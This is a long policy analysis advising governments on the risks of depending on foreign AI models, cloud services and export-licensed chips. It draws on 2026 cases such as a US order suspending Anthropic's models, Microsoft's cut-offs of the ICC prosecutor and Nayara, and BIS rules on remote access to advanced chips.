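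Published American policy had given European officials no reason to expect the cut-off. When the department abandoned the January 2025 rule on AI exports, it said the rule would have stifled innovation. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

### Three readings of the order

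Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the order a "kneejerk response" to the reported safeguard bypass. In his view, the administration used export controls because it had no other tool, and European fears of a deliberate "kill switch" were overblown. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do so than shutting off one of its most profitable companies.

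Much of what happened fits this account. The order came three days after the launch, hurt American customers as well as foreign ones, and ended once Anthropic had fixed the reported problem and made its commitments. No report of the letter mentions a demand on a foreign government. The claim that Washington had no other tool is weaker. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. A request might have worked with Anthropic too, although OpenAI had just seen the government issue an order against a competitor.

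Others thought the government was punishing Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, who wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic's tests suggest that the government singled it out for something other companies' models could also do, though Anthropic was defending its own product.

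The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this reading, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two episodes as parts of one system in which the government approves advanced models before release. Still, the government gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties but only made a request to OpenAI. Hostility may explain that difference, even if it does not explain the government's general concern about powerful models.

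Many European officials and researchers cared less about the motive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* concludes that users outside the United States, including those in allied countries, can lose access to an advanced model overnight if the US government wishes. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the episode a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. RUSI's conclusion is the best supported of the three readings because it requires only that the government gave the order and the company obeyed. The council's reading is a forecast, and a single order that was later reversed is weak evidence for it.

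The motive still matters for estimating how likely another cut-off is. If Reiners is right, an importing state should worry most in the weeks after the launch of an unusually powerful model, when somebody may find a flaw in its safeguards. If the government was targeting Anthropic, the state should watch each supplier's relations with Washington and could reduce its risk by using a supplier in better standing. Under either explanation, the state's own relations with Washington are not the main warning sign, although they were for Iran and Russia.

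Allied governments complained but did not retaliate. A spokesman for the European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews (2026), and President Macron used a G7 summit on 17 June to press for access through "trusted partners". The UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that limits on foreign access also shut out other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

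The harm to users is poorly documented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of America's allies, and more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Neither account quantifies the damage. It was probably modest for most customers, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have built anything important on it, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. The same order against a model that a tax office had used for two years would have done far more harm, but June's experience is little help in estimating how much.

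The disruption at home may also have shortened the cut-off. American companies lost the models too, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a harsh critic of Anthropic, was among those who warned against restricting access to America's best models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). This protection for foreign customers could weaken if suppliers adopt controls based on users' nationality, which Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider. Once suppliers can reliably tell foreigners from Americans, a future order could cut off only foreign customers, and fewer American companies would complain on their behalf.

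### American limits since June

After 30 June the government relied more on influencing who gets a new model first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Such a delay doesn't interrupt anything foreign customers already use, but it leaves them behind American users for a while. This matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws.

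Mythos remained harder to get. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that on 1 July, after the export controls ended, the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access and was using an OpenAI security model in the meantime. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again restricted the model to vetted partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises a CNBC report that the US government now has to approve the lists of partners who receive such models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not approve releases.

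In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models, but it kept the text secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That month the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation.

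Formal controls on frontier models have loosened since the G7 summit, because the only known order against specific models ended two weeks after it. Reiners writes that controls "have only tightened" since the summit, and his case is stronger if informal approval counts as a control. Informal control is harder for an importing state to plan around, since a ministry can at least check whether a published rule covers it. Washington can also write detailed public limits when it chooses, as it did in a November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips, which covers companies with headquarters or parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

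### Checks for a buyer

A buyer should first ask how much notice it would get for each way the service could end. A contract can require six months' warning before the supplier retires a version or changes its prices, but it cannot delay a government order. Anthropic itself had no warning in June. The buyer can still ask the supplier to promise to report any such order at once where the law allows, say which models it affects, and keep the buyer's stored data available for download. The contract should also state what happens if the buyer's ownership changes.

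The ministry should next find out exactly which model each of its systems uses. Suppliers often offer both a pinned version, which stays fixed until its retirement date, and a general name that leads to the newest release. Greenberg Traurig warns particularly about systems that adopt the latest model automatically. A ministry with that setting could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June without deciding to, and lost access to it on 12 June. The firm also advises checking software bought from other vendors, which may use a model the ministry has never heard of.

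Pinning a version does not prove that its behaviour stays the same, since the supplier may still change the filters or instructions around it. To check, the ministry needs a fixed set of test questions drawn from its own work, with agreed answers, and it needs more of them than most buyers would guess. Suppose the model gets 90 per cent right. For an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall to 85 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a standard formula gives the number of questions for each round of testing:

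(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

About 200 questions would be enough to detect a fall to 80 per cent. Asking the same questions in every round usually reduces the number needed somewhat. A ministry that tests weekly at this setting should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before complaining to the supplier.

Such a test detects accidental decline well but can easily miss sabotage. A model altered to mislead on one subject, such as a border dispute, could pass 680 questions about tax law. The ministry should therefore include questions on its most sensitive subjects and send the whole test through ordinary staff accounts, so that the supplier cannot easily tell it from real work.

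The ministry also needs a second supplier, but buying Fable 5 through Amazon as well as from Anthropic would not have protected it in June. An older Anthropic model or one from OpenAI would have kept it going, but an American order covering a whole class of models could stop all of these at once. To guard against that risk, the ministry needs a supplier under another government's jurisdiction or an open-weight model on machines it controls. The fallback can be weaker than the main model, as long as it does the essential work well enough.

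The ministry has to test the substitute model before it needs to switch. Greenberg Traurig notes that a customer may have to review data-handling rules, validation procedures and regulations for its sector before moving work to another model. In a government department, this review can easily take longer than the 18 days the June order lasted. If the ministry finishes the review in advance and then runs real work through the substitute for a day every few months, it will know how many answers get worse and which programs break.

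Finally, the ministry should keep its own copies of everything it would need to switch suppliers, including its instructions for the model, test questions and answers, records of past conversations, and examples used to customise the model. It also needs the original text of any documents it has indexed for search, because an index built with one company's model generally does not work with another's. Staff should download all of this on a schedule and check that the second supplier's system can read it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so the ministry should also ask what data the supplier keeps, for how long, and how the ministry could get it deleted if it lost its account.

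## Assessing foreign cloud services

A ministry that rents a foreign company's machines has more control than one that rents the company's model. It chooses the software, can keep copies of its data elsewhere and may be able to visit the data centre. But the machines are part of a larger system that the supplier operates. The ministry's fraud investigators need several parts of that system every day, even though the data centre is only a few miles away.

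### What the supplier has to keep running

When a cloud service is disrupted, login usually fails first. When a user signs in, the cloud's identity service checks who they are and issues a token, a signed digital pass that often lasts about an hour. Programs also use tokens, for example to fetch files from storage. If the identity service stops, people and programs already signed in can continue until their tokens expire. The machines may still be running after that, but nobody can use them.

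The control software starts, stops, moves and repairs the rented machines. Without it, running machines carry on, but any that crash stay down and the ministry can't add new ones. If the ministry has 200 machines and each crashes once every 100 days on average, about 200 × (1 − e^(−t/100)) would be down after t days without control software. That is about 19 machines after ten days and 52 after a month.

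Encryption makes restarts riskier. Cloud companies encrypt stored data, and a key service releases the decryption key when a machine starts. A running machine keeps the key in memory, so investigators may not notice that the key service has failed until a routine restart leaves a disk unreadable. If somebody destroys the only copy of the key, the data is lost for good, even if the disks are still in the country.

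Billing failures do harm more slowly, because suppliers generally send warnings before they suspend an account for non-payment and wait longer still before deleting its data. But under sanctions, a bank may block the payment even when the supplier wants to keep the customer. Losing security updates doesn't interrupt the service immediately, but the ministry can't patch the parts of the system that the supplier controls.

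Large clouds commonly share login, billing and some control software across many countries. A local data centre helps only if these services also run locally. In the British Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, worried about data centres in Virginia that run services critical to the British public sector. Microsoft's Hugh Milward told the committee that about 1,800 of the about 10,000 AI services customers could reach through Azure, the company's cloud, were available from within the UK.

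Accidents can also interrupt these services. *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed in November 2026 while EU leaders were meeting in Dublin to discuss AI. President Macron and the French AI company Mistral were among those who renewed calls to rely less on American technology.

### The prosecutor's email

The most disputed cloud cut-off concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025. That May, the Associated Press quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025).

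Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the court itself. In February 2026 Milward went further and told the British committee that the court had made the decision to disconnect Khan. Martin Wrigley, an MP, objected that Khan was unlikely to have given up his own account. Milward answered that the court can switch its own users' accounts on and off, as Parliament's digital service can.

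Both sides agree that Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, but they dispute who disabled it. Microsoft's version may be accurate, but the court had little choice. If the court had kept Khan connected, Microsoft would have had to cut him off itself or risk prosecution. According to the news site NL Times, the Dutch software expert Bert Hubert told de Volkskrant that Microsoft had promised only weeks earlier that this would never happen.

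The court then began to reduce its dependence. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), published by Justice Info, reports that staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw, and that in October 2025 the court confirmed it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company. Replacing the rest would be harder because the prosecutor's office also kept evidence on systems from two other American companies, one of them under a five-year contract.

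The United States sanctioned the whole court on 9 October 2026. The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne had earlier told Justice Info that such a step would "bring things to a halt". But on the day of the sanctions, the US Treasury also issued General License 14, which permits certain telecommunications and enterprise software transactions with the court (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). The licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), summarising de Volkskrant.

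The licence is weak protection because the Treasury can withdraw it. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, reports that the court and its supporters face a six-month ultimatum. An importing state in the court's position would have time to move its systems, but would be doing so under threat.

### Nayara and the Israeli military

On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity, because the Russian company Rosneft owned 49.13 per cent of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. The company lost access to Outlook, Teams and its own data, according to S&P Global. It sued in the Delhi High Court and used an Indian supplier, Rediff, for temporary email.

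Rediff (2025) dates the suspension to Monday 28 July and the restoration to 10 am on Wednesday. The court was already dealing with Nayara's petition that Monday, so the trouble may have begun earlier. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) also reports that the refinery cut its output, but attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Microsoft's suspension disrupted office work, but no report shows that it stopped any fuel supplies.

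Nayara called the suspension Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions and argued that neither Indian nor American law required it. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was holding talks with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Microsoft did not publicly explain why it had thought the sanctions applied. Nayara credited the court with the restoration, but Microsoft restored the service before the hearing and Nayara withdrew its petition, so the judge never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

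In this case, an American company cut off an Indian customer because of European law, so an importing state has to consider more governments than the supplier's own. A supplier with offices, staff and customers in many countries may obey any of their governments, and it may act on its lawyers' cautious reading of the law before any government orders it to.

In the third case, Microsoft enforced its own standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use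 of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud and AI services, including translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. This was a limited response to people who had objected to Microsoft's work for the Israeli military as a whole. Microsoft's terms had not stopped the surveillance earlier, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. The summary also cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

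How Microsoft cut off service matters to a buyer as much as why it did so. Microsoft says it worked from its own business records and never looked at the customer's files. It could then disable particular subscriptions and leave the rest running. Cloud companies usually know which organisation holds each account, so they can cut off one foreign ministry without disabling the service for everybody, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

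### Orders to stop and orders to hand over data

American sanctions forbid US persons to provide services to anyone on a sanctions list. A company set up under American law is a US person, and so are its foreign branches. The ban applies whether the server is in Virginia or The Hague, because the offence is providing the service. According to the Justice Info article, the maximum criminal penalty is twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

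A subsidiary set up under another country's law often falls outside this definition, but this gives the listed customer limited protection. The subsidiary normally needs its American parent's software, updates and engineers, which the parent can't provide for that customer.

A sanctions listing takes effect at once unless the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) allows time to end existing dealings, and that time can be short. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed until 17 September to end dealings with certain people listed on 18 August 2026. A similar licence for people listed on 5 June 2025 expired on 8 July. A ministry that needs six months to move its data therefore can't wait for a listing before it starts.

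Many European buyers worry more about the CLOUD Act than about sanctions. This 2018 American law requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data that they possess or control when they receive a valid demand, such as a warrant, even if they store the data abroad. The service continues, and the customer may never hear of the demand. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the CLOUD Act supports the panopticon effect, while sanctions use the chokepoint effect.

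Officials who confuse the two laws may buy the wrong protection. If the ministry alone holds the encryption keys, the supplier can give investigators only encrypted files, but it can still cut off the service by closing the account. A backup copy with another company helps the ministry survive a cut-off, but it also gives investigators a second place to demand the data from.

Choosing a local company doesn't remove the sanctions risk. In September 2026, the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court (ICC) for fear of American sanctions, according to the Russian trade publication CNews (2026). Washington had not yet sanctioned the court as a whole, but it can also sanction foreign companies that support a sanctioned person, and a small supplier may be unwilling to test how far that power extends. A few weeks after ProcoliX left, American suppliers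 got a licence to keep serving the court.

### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

Suppliers sell "sovereign clouds" to customers with these worries, and the label covers designs that would behave very differently in a cut-off.

The simplest arrangement is a supplier's local subsidiary, such as Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which runs data centres with local staff under local law. Microsoft has added a European partner to oversee engineers' access to its own European service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). This should make it harder for an engineer to meddle secretly, but it can't force Microsoft to issue an update or keep an account open.

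Milward also told the committee that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end" and had written commitments into its contracts. Another MP, Charlie Maynard, replied that the US government had "a much bigger stick" than anyone else. Maynard's objection carries more weight if a cut-off is sudden, because a company normally has to obey an order while it challenges it, unless a court suspends the order.

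Microsoft also offered to keep a copy of its source code in a secure vault in Switzerland. One customer quoted by NL Times said this was of no use to him. The code might help a government with months to spare and the engineers to build and maintain a very large system from it, but it wouldn't get a ministry back online the week it lost service.

In the second design, a separate local company runs the foreign supplier's software under licence. In France, Orange and Capgemini's company Bleu does this with Microsoft's software, and Thales's company S3NS does it with Google's. The supplier doesn't control accounts day to day, and local engineers can inspect updates before installing them. But the engineers can't write the updates, and the operator still depends on its licence. An operator could also withdraw out of fear, as ProcoliX did.

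An air-gapped installation, which has no connection to outside networks, gives the most protection against remote disablement. The customer owns or leases the hardware and runs the login service, control software and keys on site. Since October 2026 Microsoft has offered AI and programming tools for customers' own hardware, including disconnected systems. Milward described Azure Local, the underlying product, as able to run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". He did not tell the MPs how long that period was or which workloads he meant, so a buyer should get both in writing.

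Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) points to a gap "between operational control and genuine supplier independence". All three designs have this gap, because the original supplier still writes and signs the updates. Isolation also has drawbacks. In Zorz's interview *Sovereignty vs. security* (2026), Microsoft's Roger Halbheer argues that sovereignty starts with security and that most organisations underestimate how much speed they lose. Microsoft has an interest in this argument, but it is partly right, because an isolated system gets its fixes late and somebody has to carry them in.

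The table gives typical arrangements, and contracts vary. The times are estimates from how each design works.

| Design | Who holds the encryption keys | Who signs updates | How long it can run disconnected | Effect of sanctions on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's local subsidiary | Supplier, or the customer if it pays for its own key system | Supplier | Hours if login runs abroad; weeks or more if every essential service is local | The parent must stop helping, and the service probably ends |
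| Local operator with licensed software | Operator or customer | Supplier; the operator checks and installs them | Weeks to months, depending on the licence | Updates and support stop; the operator may withdraw too |
| Air-gapped installation | Customer | Supplier; the customer carries them in | Months or longer, until a licence or certificate expires or spares run out | Updates, support and new parts stop; the system keeps running |

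### The disconnection test

The ministry should test a sovereign cloud by cutting its connection to the supplier and seeing what stops, rather than rely on the supplier's description. It should write this test into the contract before signing, while it still has bargaining power. Ministry staff or an independent tester should run the test on a full copy of the system with real work.

For a month, the testers record every external connection the system makes. They then block all these connections, including the supplier's remote maintenance line. The supplier's employees, even those who live nearby, must stay away and not answer the phone, because sanctions might forbid them to help. Many local subsidiaries would probably fail the test for this reason alone.

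A weekend is too short for a disconnection test. If login tokens last an hour, the licence file 30 days and a security certificate 90 days, a two-day test would show only what happens when the tokens expire. The supplier should list every expiry date in the system, and the test should run past the last one. If that would take too long, the testers can move the clocks forward on an isolated copy of the system.

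| Action | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Before the cut, the supplier's administrators try to close a test account and switch off a machine | Local staff block both commands, or reverse them within an hour |
| A new employee signs in and another resets a password | Both succeed using only servers inside the country |
| Staff switch off every machine and start them all again | Every machine returns with readable data, within the longest outage the ministry can bear |
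| Staff unplug a working server | Its work moves to another server, and a local engineer fits a spare |
| Staff replace an encryption key | Old and new files both open |
| Staff install a security update from a disk | The system accepts the signature and runs normally afterwards |
| The system passes its last expiry date | Nothing stops or slows down |
| Staff restore the latest backup on another company's machines | The essential programs run and give the same answers as before |
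| Staff reconnect the system | No delayed command from the supplier deletes data or closes an account |

The full restart is the most revealing of these tests, because a missing login or key service can go unnoticed for weeks on machines that are already running. The first test matters because a real cut-off may begin with a command from the supplier, before the connection is lost. Passing the update test shows only that updates can be brought in offline. After a real cut-off there might be no new updates, so the ministry also needs a plan to isolate the system further as it ages.

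A supplier can't disconnect a cloud shared by thousands of customers for one ministry's test, so the ministry should record the service as having failed and focus on restoring the backup elsewhere. That may be enough for a system the ministry can do without for a few days. For tax collection or emergency calls, it should ask for one of the other designs.

The testers should report how many days the system ran and which function failed first. A pass alone wouldn't distinguish a system that lasts 31 days from one that lasts a year. The ministry should repeat the test every year and after any major update, because a new version can require a connection to the supplier that the old one didn't.

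## Assessing export licences and guarantees of supply

A system that passes the disconnection test can run without its foreign supplier, but expanding it still requires imported accelerators. If the finance ministry wants more of them for its basement, the supplier state can refuse to license the export. The effects of a refused licence are slower than those of a closed cloud account, but a refusal can also come with little warning. In November 2026 the United States extended its licence requirement to five more countries four days after announcing the change.

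### Expansion, replacement and repair

An American export licence normally specifies the buyer, the goods, the quantity and an expiry date. A ministry that wants more chips than its licence covers has to wait for a new licence. Replacement boards are controlled in the same way as new ones, so they may also need a licence unless an exception for repairs applies.

In 2022, the United States began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators to China, but it let the company keep sending A100 chips and parts there until 1 March 2023. This was to support US customers, for example with repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Chinese customers who wanted new chips depended on a licence that might never be granted.

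Being unable to buy additional accelerators usually does more harm than being unable to replace failed ones. Suppose the ministry has 1,000 accelerators, 5 per cent of those still working fail each year, and it can't get spares. After three years it has 1,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 857, enough for 86 per cent of its work if the workload hasn't changed. If the workload has grown by 50 per cent a year, it needs 1,000 × 1.5³ = 3,375 accelerators and has only about a quarter of them. More efficient models would narrow the gap, but a ministry that has just started using AI has more reason to worry about future orders than about spares.

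A licence can also give American buyers priority over foreign ones. Conditions for sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker shipped to customers in the United States. They also barred the maker from diverting factory capacity from chips for American users. Washington could attach similar conditions to licences for any country, whose buyers would then have to wait behind American ones in a shortage.

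### Goods made outside America

American export law covers many goods that never pass through the United States. A foreign-made product can fall under it if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. The foreign direct product rule can cover even a product with no American parts. It applies to controlled products made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of that technology.

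If a French company designs a powerful accelerator and TSMC makes it in Taiwan for a buyer in Brazil, the shipment may need an American licence because TSMC's production lines rely on American machines. An importing state that chooses a European or Asian chip to escape American control therefore has to check where the chip is made and with what equipment.

In 1982, President Reagan tried to use an American company's patents to block delivery of French-made turbine parts, but failed because France could order the factory to deliver them. Taiwan could give TSMC the same order today, but if TSMC obeyed, it would risk losing the American machines, spare parts and software it needs to keep producing.

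The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended the approach to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### From three tiers to five named countries

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy with few limits, arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect to be refused, and the rest faced limits on quantity. Germany was in the top tier and Poland in the middle one, although both belong to the EU and NATO. Companies generally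 had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, notes that the uncertainty extended to provisions that only repeated older guidance.

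When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, one question was whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could now buy advanced chips without a licence. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it could not. Exporters still needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company operated. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the May 2025 decision never suspended this requirement, because BIS had introduced it in November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule. Buyers who had taken the announcement as permission to buy without a licence were therefore mistaken.

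The replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies at once and BIS collects public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment. A recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so searching the rule for the old term will find little.

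Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS named these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there would end up elsewhere, above all in China. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

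Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore is a close security partner. Neither had quarrelled with Washington as Iran and Russia had before they were cut off. A state can apparently lose easy access to chips because of what smugglers or foreign tenants do on its territory. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. To avoid these penalties, an importing state needs customs officers and company registers good enough to show where its chips are and who uses them.

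The new requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor waits for one. The Malaysian government could get computing power quickly by renting it from the American company, but it would then depend on a foreign cloud service that can stop within hours.

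The exemption doesn't help local chip designers either. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries with a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Brazilian company that sends its own design to Taiwan to be made may therefore need a licence from the same office as a company that buys from Nvidia.

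### Restrictions on chips already delivered

The November rule also affects how owners may use chips they already have. A party that knows advanced chips are for a data centre must get a licence if the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. The control applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

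BIS draws the line at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's power. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips

By this figure, 758 H100s fall just below the threshold and 759 exceed it. Nvidia rounds its published speeds, so an operator should leave a margin. At eight chips to a server, 758 H100s fill about 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt. The same threshold will allow fewer chips as each one gets faster. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it.

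Only chips serving restricted customers count towards the threshold, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 5,000 H100s can rent 300 of them to a Chinese carmaker's local subsidiary and stay below it. If the operator rents out 400 at each of two sites, the need for a licence depends on whether the sites are linked. BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance their work as a single system, so linked sites would count as 800 chips and require a licence.

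The control also covers changes of use after delivery. Suppose a national cloud company bought 800 H100s in 2025 for local universities and wants to rent them to a Chinese company in 2027. The cloud company needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American exporter. BIS reviews such applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

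Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The US government can therefore put pressure on owners who will want more chips later, without disabling their data centres remotely. Owners who do not plan to expand have less to fear from this threat, although breaking US export law can bring other penalties.

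The American position had been more relaxed for years. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Operators in Southeast Asia built a business partly on that advice. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, so operators can't assume that their past contracts are safe.

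The commercial effects came quickly. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Singapore's government said it was studying the details, and Garekar writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. A government that expected foreign tenants to help pay for a national data centre now has to check whether the project is viable without them.

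The past practice of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was little help in predicting the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." An embassy that follows only the Commerce Department, which houses BIS, could miss the next change.

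The rule loosened controls in one respect, by formally repealing most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for the weights of advanced closed models. A developer that wants to install such a model on a foreign government's own machines now faces one fewer obstacle. The repeal does not protect users of hosted models from another order like the one to Anthropic in June 2026, because the government issued that order under a different power.

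### Terms to settle before ordering

Before signing a purchase contract, a ministry should ask the seller for the export licence's quantity, expiry date and conditions. It should also find out whether the licence covers spare boards and repairs, and whether a faulty board can go abroad for repair and come back without a new application. If the answers are unclear, the ministry can order spares with the first shipment, since one approval may then cover both.

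The contract should also state who bears the loss if the government refuses an export licence. Sellers usually excuse themselves from delivering in that case, but a buyer can still negotiate the return of its deposit. The buyer shouldn't pay for a new building, cooling and power lines until the order is licensed.

Many governments rent out spare capacity in their data centres. The operator needs to trace each tenant's ownership to its ultimate parent before accepting it, record how many chips it uses, and repeat the ownership check when the tenant changes hands. Otherwise a foreign takeover of one tenant could put the ministry's own future orders at risk.

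A standing authorisation would be better than a separate licence for every order. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one that let trusted data centres receive most of the controlled goods they needed if they met certain prerequisites. The ministry should ask whether its operator can still qualify. Even a standing authorisation can end, because BIS may revise, suspend or revoke its licences without notice.

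### The assurances states have received

Several governments have sought a firmer commitment than a licence. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The discussion gave no country any rights, and Reiners mentions no guarantee that came out of it.

The EU had a better opportunity later that month, when it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an alliance of Western AI supply chains. France had blocked EU membership until it received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but he did not receive even an informal one.

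The EU therefore gained some protection for its exports and none for its imports. France could insist on the export protection because Washington wanted the EU to join. By the time Viola asked for protection for imports, the EU had given up that advantage or was about to. A state that wants a supply guarantee should ask for it before agreeing to what the supplier state wants in return.

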